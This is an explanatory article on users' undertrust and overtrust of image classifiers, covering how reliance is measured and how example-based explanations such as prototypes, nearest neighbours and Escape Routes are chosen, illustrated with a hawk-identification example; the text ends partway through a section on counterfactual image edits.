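# Undertrust and overtrust in neural network classifiers, and how the choice of explanation affects both

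## What undertrust and overtrust mean

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of categories. Its developers train it on many inputs whose categories they already know. People use classifiers to identify plants in phone pictures and to look for disease in medical scans. All classifiers make mistakes, so the user has to decide each time whether to accept the output. Undertrust is rejecting an output that is correct, and overtrust is accepting one that is wrong.

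A birdwatcher photographs a hawk and runs the picture through a bird classifier, which identifies it as a Cooper's hawk. She isn't sure, because Cooper's hawk looks a lot like its smaller relative, the sharp-shinned hawk, and size is hard to judge in a photograph. The classifier's answer may be right or wrong, and she may accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The name is right | The name is wrong |
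|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| She does not follow it | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, used this scheme in an experiment in which 33 employees of an American national laboratory played assistant botanists. Participants saw a leaf and a recommended name, chose "Follow" or "Don't Follow", and then learned whether the classifier had been correct and whether their decision had been a good one. Undertrust is not following a correct prediction, and overtrust is following a wrong one. Appropriate trust is following correct predictions and not following wrong ones.

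These definitions depend only on whether the person accepted the classifier's answer and whether that answer was correct. If the birdwatcher refuses a wrong name on a whim, she has shown appropriate trust, even if she then writes down another wrong species. Refusing a correct name is undertrust, even if her reasons are sensible. A person who accepts every answer never commits undertrust, and a person who refuses every answer never commits overtrust, so a fall in one error means little unless we also know how the other changed.

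The definitions also leave out how harmful each error is, which depends on the task. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes how a team of computer scientists and psychologists chose AI-assisted mushroom hunting as a high-risk task. Someone who trusts a wrong "edible" may be poisoned, while someone who rejects a correct "edible" only loses a meal. In other tasks, undertrust can be the more dangerous error. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers of AI products, gives the example of a hiker who uses a plant-identifying app to avoid plants that cause allergies. A hiker who doesn't believe the app when it correctly identifies poison oak may get a rash.

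### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Both errors are older than image classifiers. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people deal with automation in general and defined four terms. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. When the danger is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will be false most of the times it goes off, and designers who overlook that rarity build alarms that operators learn to ignore. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse could promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's error may have begun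 with the system's designers.

Lee and See proposed in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust is a large part of why people misuse and disuse automation. Their review opens with examples of both. Pilots left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they could have provided.

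Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as behaviour. They connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An expert birdwatcher who trusts the classifier may therefore reject more of its identifications than a beginner who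 trusts it less.

Experiments have found that people's reported trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants reported the same trust in two versions of a highly accurate classifier, one with explanations that were faithful to its workings and one with explanations that were not, but they followed the version with faithful explanations more often. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation might have been expected to miss its failures, but detected 53.4% of them in one condition, against 18.7% for the other participants. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do with it. The table defines undertrust and overtrust as errors of reliance,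 despite the word "trust" in both names.

Lee and See used "overtrust" differently, to mean a *level* of trust that exceeds what the system can do. They called the opposite condition distrust, and trust that matches the system's capability calibrated trust. If the birdwatcher knows that the classifier gets nine hawks in ten right, trusts it to exactly that degree, and accepts every name it gives, her trust is well calibrated. Yet one time in ten she accepts a wrong name, and each of those times counts as overtrust in the table.

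To avoid those errors, her trust would have to change from one photograph to the next. In Lee and See's terms, *resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and *specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. An explanation of a single prediction is meant to make trust more specific, by helping the user judge that prediction. Google PAIR's goal is for the user to know when to trust the predictions and when to apply their own judgement.

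Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary. The keywords of a systematic review by Mehrotra and co-authors (2024) include "appropriate trust", "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance". In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) defined overtrust as accepting incorrect AI recommendations and undertrust as rejecting correct ones, which agrees with the table. They also pointed out that studies differ in how they measure trust, and in whether users see the AI's suggestion immediately or must first commit to their own answer.

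### From photograph to predicted class

What can a classifier offer the birdwatcher besides a name? The answer depends on what happens between the photograph and the output.

A classifier's *classes* are the categories it can choose from, in this case species of bird. Its *training examples* are the labelled photographs its developers trained it on. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its outputs fit the labels more closely, without anyone writing rules about features such as the shape of a hawk's tail.

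The network transforms a new photograph in stages, and near the end it has turned the photograph into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called the *embedding*. The distance between two embeddings measures how similarly the network treats the two photographs, with a smaller distance meaning greater similarity. A person may judge their similarity differently.

The network uses the embedding to compute a *score* for every class, and the class with the highest score is the *predicted class*. For the hawk on the fence, the scores might be 0.62 for Cooper's hawk, 0.35 for sharp-shinned hawk and 0.03 for all other classes combined. If the screen shows only the predicted class, the birdwatcher cannot tell this case from one in which Cooper's hawk scored 0.99. Google PAIR describes two ways to show more: a short list of the most likely classes ("poison oak, maple leaf, blackberry leaf") or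 a percentage beside the prediction. Neither guarantees that the prediction is right, since a network can give a high score to a wrong class. An ordinary classifier also has to pick from the classes it has, so it will assign one of them even to a photograph of a species that was missing from the training examples.

Some research on trust used classifiers simpler than neural networks. Yang and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. It worked from 14 measured features of each leaf, such as elongation, and was right 71% of the time. The four outcomes apply to it just as they do to a neural network. Explaining it is different, though, because people can understand a feature like "elongation", while the numbers in an embedding usually have no names.

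### Explanations by feature and by example

Some explanations are based on features. A *saliency map* is an overlay on the image that highlights the regions that counted most toward the prediction. *Feature weights* are numbers that show how strongly each input feature, such as wing length, counted for or against the predicted class.

Explanations like these can expose a classifier that is right for bad reasons. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts a well-known demonstration in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures where only the wolves had snow behind them. The classifier came to depend on the snow, and participants who saw explanations of its predictions trusted it less, as the researchers had intended. But *CX-ToM* (2021), which tested a different method of explanation against saliency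 maps, argues that the maps help people find the region behind a decision without necessarily reflecting how the network got from the region to the decision. If the map highlights the hawk's tail, the birdwatcher still has to know what about the tail favours one species over the other.

The other family, example-based explanations, shows the user more pictures and leaves her to draw a conclusion by comparing them with her own. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and a combination of both with 274 participants, citing mixed evidence on how these styles affect reliance.

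The designer chooses which pictures she sees, and Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) named two of the options in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*. A *normative explanation* shows examples from a single class, to convey what that class looks like. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, an entry in the company's design guidelines for AI, reproduces one, a set of drawings from which a network learned what an avocado looks like. A *comparative explanation* shows examples from other classes that resemble the input, either alone or beside examples of the predicted class. To help a user decide whether to believe "poison oak", for example, Google PAIR's plant app shows the most similar images of poison oak along with the most similar images of other leaves. For the hawk, a normative explanation would be a row of Cooper's hawks, and a comparative one would include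 sharp-shinned hawks.

"Examples from a single class" still leaves room for very different pictures. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, sorts examples by whether they resemble the input and whether they have the same prediction:

- A typical example has the same prediction as the input, and may or may not look like it.
- A similar example looks like the input, and its prediction may be the same or different.
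- A counterfactual example looks like the input but has a different prediction. For a patient whom a model classes as diabetic, this could be someone nearly identical with lower blood sugar, whom the model classes as healthy.

A designer can show a row of the most representative Cooper's hawks in the collection, or a row of the Cooper's hawks most similar to the bird being identified. Both rows are normative explanations, but they could affect a person looking at an unusual hawk quite differently.

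### Two hypotheses

The idea that *typical examples cause undertrust* comes from the case of the unusual hawk. Adult Cooper's hawks have blue-grey backs and reddish bars across the breast, while young ones are brown above with brown streaks below. If the classifier correctly identifies a young hawk but shows only typical adults as examples, the birdwatcher may well think the pictures show another species and conclude that the prediction is wrong. The same could happen with any class whose members vary a lot. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (2024) discusses what to do with several prototypes (examples that represent a class) per class. It suggests that the predicted class's prototypes farthest from the input can show other valid forms of that class, which a set of near-identical adults would leave out.

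The companion hypothesis is that *comparisons curb overtrust*. Suppose now that the bird is really a sharp-shinned hawk, which the classifier has mistaken for the similar-looking Cooper's hawk. A row of Cooper's hawks will look reasonably like the photograph, and nothing on the screen suggests an alternative. If sharp-shinned hawks are shown next to them, the birdwatcher may notice that these match the photograph better. The same 2024 paper describes the closest prototypes of the other classes as "counterarguments" against the predicted class, useful for showing why an input is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues similarly suggested that, in one of their displays, a nearby example that looks like the input but belongs to a different class may be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

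The opposite effects are equally plausible. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one on its content. If the birdwatcher does the same, a row of typical Cooper's hawks will make her more likely to accept the name, and the danger of typical examples is overtrust. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook tested both kinds of explanation on users of the drawing site QuickDraw and suspected that comparative examples sometimes exposed the algorithm's limitations. A birdwatcher who sees how similar the two hawks look might start rejecting correct and incorrect names alike, which would reduce overtrust but increase undertrust.

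## How the two errors are measured

Because one error can fall while the other rises, an experiment has to report a separate rate for each:

- The *undertrust rate*, *u*, is the number of correct predictions rejected, divided by the number of all correct predictions.
- The *overtrust rate*, *o*, is the number of wrong predictions followed, divided by the number of all wrong predictions.

Suppose the classifier names 80 of 100 hawks correctly. If the birdwatcher rejects 8 of those 80 names and accepts 10 of the 20 wrong ones, then *u* is 8/80, or 10%, and *o* is 10/20, or 50%.

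Some studies divide by all trials instead. In the leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues, 20 of the 27 recommendations in each condition were correct and 7 were wrong, and they report overtrust and undertrust as percentages of all 27. A participant who followed every recommendation would have an overtrust rate of 100% by the definition above, but only 26% by theirs.

The choice of denominator can change which error looks more common. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI system that was correct in 75% of trials. With the simplest display, participants rejected correct advice in 24.2% of all trials and followed wrong advice in 14.1%, so undertrust looks more common as a share of all trials. But because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, those figures mean that participants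 rejected 32% of the correct advice and followed 56% of the wrong advice, and by that measure overtrust looks more common.

### Accuracy depends on how often the classifier is right

If the classifier is correct with probability *p*, the user makes the right accept-or-reject decision with probability

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

The first term covers the correct predictions she follows, and the second covers the wrong ones she rejects. Here are two invented displays for the bird classifier, with the same users and the same error rates whatever the value of *p*:

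| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrust rate | 10% | 20% |
| Overtrust rate | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 50% of predictions are correct | 55% | 65% |
| Accuracy if 80% of predictions are correct | 76% | 74% |

Compared with A, design B makes users reject 10 more of every 100 correct predictions and 30 more of every 100 wrong ones. If *p* is the classifier's accuracy, B improves users' accuracy only when 0.30(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.10*p*, or when *p* is below 0.75. More generally, a design that lowers overtrust but raises undertrust improves users' accuracy only when the fall in overtrust divided by the rise in undertrust exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, overtrust must fall by more than nine points for each point that undertrust rises. With one that is right 80% of the time, a user who followed every prediction without looking at the pictures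 would also be right 80% of the time, which is more often than users are with either design.

An experimenter who tested A and B on equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions would find B ahead by ten points and might recommend it for a classifier on which it does harm. Balanced test sets are common because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes for people to react to. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tested explanations for a classifier that detects fake hotel reviews. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews that each participant saw so that exactly half of its answers were correct. This is a sensible way to estimate *u* and *o*, but a poor way to estimate how much an explanation would improve decisions in ordinary use, where overtrust has far fewer opportunities to do damage.

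One remedy is to put the measured rates into the formula with a realistic *p*. The result is approximate, because people adapt to the classifier they are using. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people tended to over-rely on highly skilled AI agents and under-rely on less skilled ones. Users who see a wrong label half the time may become warier than they would be in real use.

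A test set with many correct predictions has the opposite bias, because it favors displays that make people follow more advice, whether or not the advice is correct. The most detailed display in the used-car experiment showed the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. Participants who saw it decided correctly in 66.9% of trials, compared with 61.8% for the simplest display. They followed more of the correct advice (77.4% compared with 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%). If half the advice had been correct, the same rates would have given 56.4% and 55.8% correct decisions, a gain of about half a point instead of five.

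The value of *p* can also vary between classes within one classifier. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) studies reliance on AI under class imbalance, where some classes are much more frequent than others. A bird classifier might be right 95% of the time about a common hawk and 60% about a rare one. Design A would then suit the common hawk and design B the rare one.

Like the definitions it is based on, the formula makes two simplifications. It treats both errors as equally bad, and it counts rejecting a wrong name as a success even if the user does not know the right one. The second simplification makes no difference when there are only two possible answers, as with the hotel reviews and the cars, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

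### Discrimination and willingness to follow

Two explanations can lead to the same accuracy but different errors. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right 70% of the time, and users who follow half of its recommendations at random and so make the right decision half the time. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Accuracy is 60% in both cases. With the first explanation, the undertrust rate is 57% and the overtrust rate is zero. With the second, the undertrust rate is 14% and the overtrust rate is 100%.

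Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can describe such differences. In this theory, each prediction, together with its example pictures, gives the birdwatcher some amount of evidence that the name is right. The evidence tends to be stronger for correct names than for wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. She follows a name when the evidence exceeds her threshold.

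Her *discrimination* is the distance between the average evidence for correct names and for wrong names, in units of their spread. Its symbol is d′, read "d prime". Her *willingness to follow* depends on where she puts the threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, *c*. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas in terms of hits and false alarms. A hit here is following a correct prediction and a false alarm is following a wrong one, so the formulas become

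d′ = z(1 − *u*) − z(*o*)

*c* = −½ [z(1 − *u*) + z(*o*)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means she follows wrong names as often as correct ones. A negative *c* means she tends to follow names, and a positive *c* means she tends to reject them.

For design A, d′ is 0.44 and *c* is −1.06. For design B, d′ is 0.84 and *c* is −0.42. Users of B therefore tell correct names from wrong ones better, and they are also less willing to follow any name. Greater caution alone does not explain the difference. If users of A became cautious enough to follow only 50% of wrong names, as users of B do, but kept the same d′, they would reject 33% of correct names, compared with 20% for users of B.

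A change in willingness alone always reduces one error and increases the other. If the birdwatcher raises her threshold, she rejects more wrong names but also more correct ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Both errors can fall only if the evidence for correct and wrong names moves far enough apart that half the gain in d′ is larger than the change in *c*. Between A and B, half the gain is 0.20 and the change in *c* is 0.64, so overtrust falls and undertrust rises. If B's users kept their better discrimination but were as willing to follow as A's users, their undertrust rate would be 7% and their overtrust rate 74%, both lower than A's.

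This also explains how B can lose to A at *p* = 0.8 despite its better discrimination. B's users are too cautious for a classifier that accurate. The best threshold depends on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. In the signal-detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral willingness to accept advice works best when the two are about equally accurate. Accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate but can hurt when the person is.

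The used-car results look quite different when measured by d′ and *c* instead of accuracy. The published rates give a d′ of about 0.31 with the simplest display and 0.38 with the richest, while *c* moved from −0.31 to −0.56. With the richest display, participants were more willing to follow the advice but hardly better at telling whether it was correct. Mishra and colleagues drew the same conclusion. Participants took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a reason to follow the advice, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

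A shift in users' threshold for evidence can also leave accuracy unchanged. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two analysts who reach the same conclusion with different decision-support systems, and argues that measures of accuracy and agreement do not show whether a system's design has shifted that threshold. Domain experts in that research were also affected.

The formulas for the two numbers assume that the evidence for correct and wrong names is normally distributed with equal spread, which can't be checked from a single pair of rates. They also cannot be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, and this can easily happen when there are few wrong predictions. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw 16 cars and received wrong advice on only about four of them, so an individual's overtrust rate could take very few values. With so few wrong predictions,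 such experiments also estimate overtrust less precisely than undertrust, and failing to find a change in overtrust is weak evidence that there was none.

A larger problem is that many experiments don't report both errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Thirteen measured over-reliance separately, and only eight measured under-reliance. Calculating d′ or *c* requires both rates.

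### What the user thought beforehand

Neither *u* nor *o* measures what the user would have said without the classifier. A birdwatcher who is already sure she saw a Cooper's hawk will accept that label whatever pictures come with it. Her agreement counts in favour of the display, even though the display may not have affected her answer.

To isolate the classifier's influence, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They then leave out every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, and calculate two proportions from the rest:

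- *Relative AI reliance* applies when the first answer was wrong and the advice is correct. It is the share of these cases in which the user switches to the correct advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* applies when the first answer was correct and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the user keeps the correct answer.

These measures can differ widely from *u* and *o*. Suppose the birdwatcher has only two species to choose from and her first answer is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 correct predictions, 70 match her first answer, and she accepts them. On the other 30 she was wrong, and she switches on 12. She rejects 18 of the 100 correct predictions, so her undertrust rate is a modest 18%. But her relative AI reliance is only 40%, because it counts only the 30 cases where she was wrong, and she kept her wrong answer in most of them.

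Suppose a user gives her own answer before seeing each of 100 wrong predictions. Her first answer is right in 70 cases, and she keeps it in 49 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. In the other 30 cases, she makes the same mistake as the classifier and keeps her answer. Her final answer matches the wrong prediction in 51 cases, so her overtrust rate is 51%, but she switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in only 21 of them.

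In the hotel-review experiment, 199 participants first classified each review themselves. About half then saw only the classifier's answer, while the others also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most toward it. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that participants had not simply become more willing to follow advice, because relative self-reliance would then have dropped significantly. But each of these percentages has a standard error of about three points, so the data are also compatible with a nine-point drop in relative self-reliance, as large as the rise in relative AI reliance.

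Researchers who collect a first answer still use different denominators. Of the cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share in which the advice was wrong and the user switched to it. With more than two options, this includes users who switch from one wrong answer to another, whom Schemmer and colleagues leave out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports several measures, including two that don't depend on whether the advice was correct.

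| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrust rate | Correct predictions rejected | All correct predictions |
| Overtrust rate | Wrong predictions followed | All wrong predictions |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the prediction | All answers |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the predicted answer | Cases where the first answer differed from it |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a correct prediction | Wrong first answers met by a correct prediction |
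| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept | Correct first answers met by a wrong prediction |

Asking for a first answer is now the norm. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did so in at least one experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may anchor on their first guess. Someone who has just typed "sharp-shinned hawk" may be reluctant to take it back, and relative AI reliance will then be lower than in normal use. Giving a first answer can also reduce overtrust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people over-rely less when they must commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. These experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the display and the procedure, and their rates may not apply to an app that shows the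 bird's name immediately. Comparisons between displays are more likely to apply, provided that every group follows the same procedure.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking users about their trust in a questionnaire is much easier than observing their behaviour. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 user studies of explanations and found that researchers measured trust either with self-report questionnaires or by observing behaviour, such as how often users agreed with the system.

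In the hotel-review experiment, too, trust ratings did not reflect a change in behaviour. Participants' average trust in the AI, rated afterwards on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though the group with highlighting had switched to correct advice more often. Raees and Papangelis point out that users may also express high trust in a system that agrees with them, which does not show how they treat it when it is wrong.

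The agreement rate measures behaviour, but it combines following correct predictions with following incorrect ones. If half the predictions were correct, users of design A would follow 85% of them and users of design B 65%. Design A would therefore score higher on trust, even though it leads to worse decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that agreement does not distinguish between relying on the AI and happening to reach the same conclusion.

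Ratings are more useful when they are compared with the system's actual performance. Ventura and colleagues did this with 418 people in the UK, who each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers then measured the difference between these ratings and the system's performance on the cases each person had seen. This difference can show whether someone's trust is too high or too low, which an average rating cannot. However, participants had difficulty separating the three questions, so their trust ratings may have been little more than guesses at accuracy. Participants also did not decide whether to follow or reject each prediction, and neither *u* nor *o* can be calculated from ratings alone.

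## How the examples are selected

An app that explains its predictions with photographs has to find them in a stored collection, usually the training examples. Most methods follow some version of this procedure:

1. Run every stored photograph through the network and save its embedding. The developers do this once, in advance.
2. Compute the embedding of the user's photograph.
3. Measure the distance from that embedding to each saved one.
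4. Filter by class, for example by keeping only photographs of the predicted class.
5. Choose what to show from the photographs that remain, such as the five closest.

The embedding usually comes from one of the network's last stages. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took it from the last convolutional layer. In one of their bird classifiers, this layer outputs 2,048 numbers for each of 49 regions of the image. They averaged over the regions to get a single list of 2,048 numbers, then measured the straight-line distance between lists.

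### Ten photographs and six rules

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, so that each photograph became a point on graph paper. The birdwatcher's photograph of a young Cooper's hawk lands at (5, 3). The app has ten stored photographs of Cooper's hawks, sharp-shinned hawks and the larger goshawks. Young birds of all three species are brown and streaked, so their photographs land near the middle, while those of adults form separate groups.

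| Stored photograph | Embedding | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| C1, adult Cooper's hawk | (1, 1) | 4.47 |
| C2, adult Cooper's hawk | (0, 1) | 5.39 |
| C3, adult Cooper's hawk | (1, 2) | 4.12 |
| C4, young Cooper's hawk | (4, 3) | 1.00 |
| S1, young sharp-shinned hawk | (4, 5) | 2.24 |
| S2, adult sharp-shinned hawk | (3, 7) | 4.47 |
| S3, adult sharp-shinned hawk | (4, 7) | 4.12 |
| G1, young goshawk | (6, 2) | 1.41 |
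| G2, adult goshawk | (9, 1) | 4.47 |
| G3, adult goshawk | (9, 2) | 4.12 |

The network's scores are 0.62 for Cooper's hawk, 0.35 for sharp-shinned hawk and 0.03 for goshawk, so its prediction is correct. Six selection rules give six different displays:

| Rule | Photographs shown |
|---|---|
| Closest to the average of the predicted class | C3 |
| One prototype and one criticism (MMD-critic) | C1, C4 |
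| Nearest neighbour in the predicted class | C4 |
| Nearest example of a different class | G1 |
| Nearest neighbour from each of the two most probable classes | C4, S1 |
| Escape Routes | C4, S1, G1 |

### Prototypes and criticisms

The simplest way to find a prototype is to average the embeddings of a class and take the stored photograph closest to the average. For the Cooper's hawks, the average is (1.5, 1.75), and the closest photograph is C3, an adult. The rule doesn't use the birdwatcher's own photograph, so everyone whose bird the app classifies as a Cooper's hawk sees C3, whether their bird is young or old.

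A single average describes a varied class badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argued that even several prototypes rarely capture a complex set of data. Their method, MMD-critic, searches for a small set of prototypes that differs as little as possible from the whole class, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the difference between the two collections of points. It then adds *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

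To do this it needs a similarity *k* between embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, gives the score of a set *S* of prototypes, drawn from *n* photographs, as

J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ),

where *i* runs over all *n* photographs, *j* and *l* run over the prototypes, and |S| is the number of prototypes. The first term is large when the prototypes resemble many members of the class. The second subtracts their similarity to one another, so a near-duplicate adds little. The algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds whichever photograph raises J most. Under certain conditions on *k*, this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible J.

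With k = exp(−d²/2), where *d* is the distance between two embeddings, the best single prototype for the Cooper's hawks is C1, because the other two adults are each only one unit away. If the designer has room for a second prototype, adding C4, the young bird, gives a J of 0.30, while adding another adult gives about 0.25. C4 is therefore chosen second, although it is the least typical of the four.

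With room for only one prototype, C4 becomes the criticism instead. MMD-critic looks for criticisms where the *witness function* is farthest from zero:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ).

Each photograph's score is its average similarity to the whole class minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The score is 0.25 for C4 and −0.11 for each of the remaining adults. A further term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

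When Kim and colleagues ran the method on photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In their pilot study, four men assigned new images to one of six groups, such as types of fox. The men were right 87.5% of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms, 75% when shown the same number of images but only prototypes, and 55% when shown images drawn at random. Four people are far too few to establish the difference between the first two figures, especially with standard deviations of 20 and 41 points. The participants also had no prediction to accept or reject.

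Like the average, MMD-critic does not use the input. C4 helps this birdwatcher because her bird happens to be young, but in a larger collection the criticisms might be a wet hawk and one in flight. Classes with few photographs in the collection can also get poor prototypes. *UniPROT* (2026) gives every prototype the same weight and reports that this improves the representation of rare classes without reducing accuracy on common ones.

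### Neighbours from one class or several

Searching outward from the input solves the problem of the young hawk. The nearest neighbour in the predicted class is C4, which looks much like the birdwatcher's own bird. But the app would also show C4 if the bird at (5, 3) were really a young sharp-shinned hawk. Nguyen and colleagues object to showing only neighbours from the predicted class because, in tasks with many similar classes, these neighbours often look deceptively like the input.

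The nearest example from any other class, or *nearest unlike neighbour*, is G1. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) that such methods always produce realistic contrasts, because they retrieve real examples, but depend on the collection containing something close enough. Another difficulty in the hawk example is that G1 is a goshawk, a species the network gave a score of only 0.03, so this rule leaves out the serious alternative, sharp-shinned hawk.

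Nguyen and colleagues instead take one nearest neighbour from each of the *K* most probable classes. With *K* = 2 the app shows C4 and S1, and with *K* = 3 it adds G1. The case for this rule is that when the prediction is wrong, the correct class is often among the other probable ones. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, their most accurate classifier put the right species first 85.83% of the time, and they give 98.63% as an example of top-ten accuracy. In their study, showing users one example from each of the top five classes reduced over-reliance compared with showing five examples from the predicted class.

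They also used these neighbours to train a second network that judges whether two photographs show the same species. When the non-matching photographs came from randomly chosen species, the birds looked too different for the network to learn fine distinctions. Photographs from the most probable species worked better. The same may well be true for people, since a picture of a duck doesn't teach a birdwatcher much about a hawk. Combining the second network's judgements with the original scores raised the best classifier's accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. Using two or three neighbours per class instead of one added at most a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests that one well-chosen picture per species provides most of the useful information, at least for a network.

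### Escape Routes

These rules return separate pictures, without showing how one class shades into another. The algorithm that Yang and colleagues built for their leaf experiment, "Escape Routes", returns connected chains:

1. Link the input and every stored example to their *k* nearest neighbours. The researchers suggest *k* = 8 as a typical setting.
2. Find the shortest route along these links from the input to every example that the links can reach.
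3. Cut each route just after the first example of a different class.
4. Delete any example that does not lie on a route to a different class.

With *k* = 2, two routes remain among the hawk photographs. One runs from the input through C4 to S1, and the other runs directly from the input to G1. The three adult Cooper's hawks link only to each other, so neither route includes them. Even if links from other photographs had reached them, they would have been kept only if they were on a route to another species.

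Each route ends in a comparative example. The earlier examples belong to the predicted class, and on longer routes they gradually come to resemble the other class. Yang and colleagues hoped this would make the difference between the classes less abrupt. They displayed the results as a grid with a column for each class, a tree of the routes, or a graph with extra links. Participants using these displays made better decisions than either people or the classifier working alone.

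In their experiment, they calculated distances from the support vector machine's output, which shows where a leaf lies relative to the boundaries between classes. Neighbours were therefore leaves that the classifier had scored similarly. The algorithm can also use a neural network's embeddings, but they did not test that.

### Editing the image instead of searching for one

If the collection has no good contrast, an app can make one by altering the user's photograph until the prediction changes. A widely used method, which Delaney and colleagues call Min-Edit and credit to Wachter and co-authors, searches for the edited image I′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

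(b(I′) − p)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁

- I is the original image and I′ the edited one.
- b(I′) is the probability that the classifier *b* gives to the other class when it receives I′.
- p is the target for that probability.
- ‖I − I′‖₁ is the total change, adding up the absolute change in every pixel.
- λ sets how much each unit of change costs.

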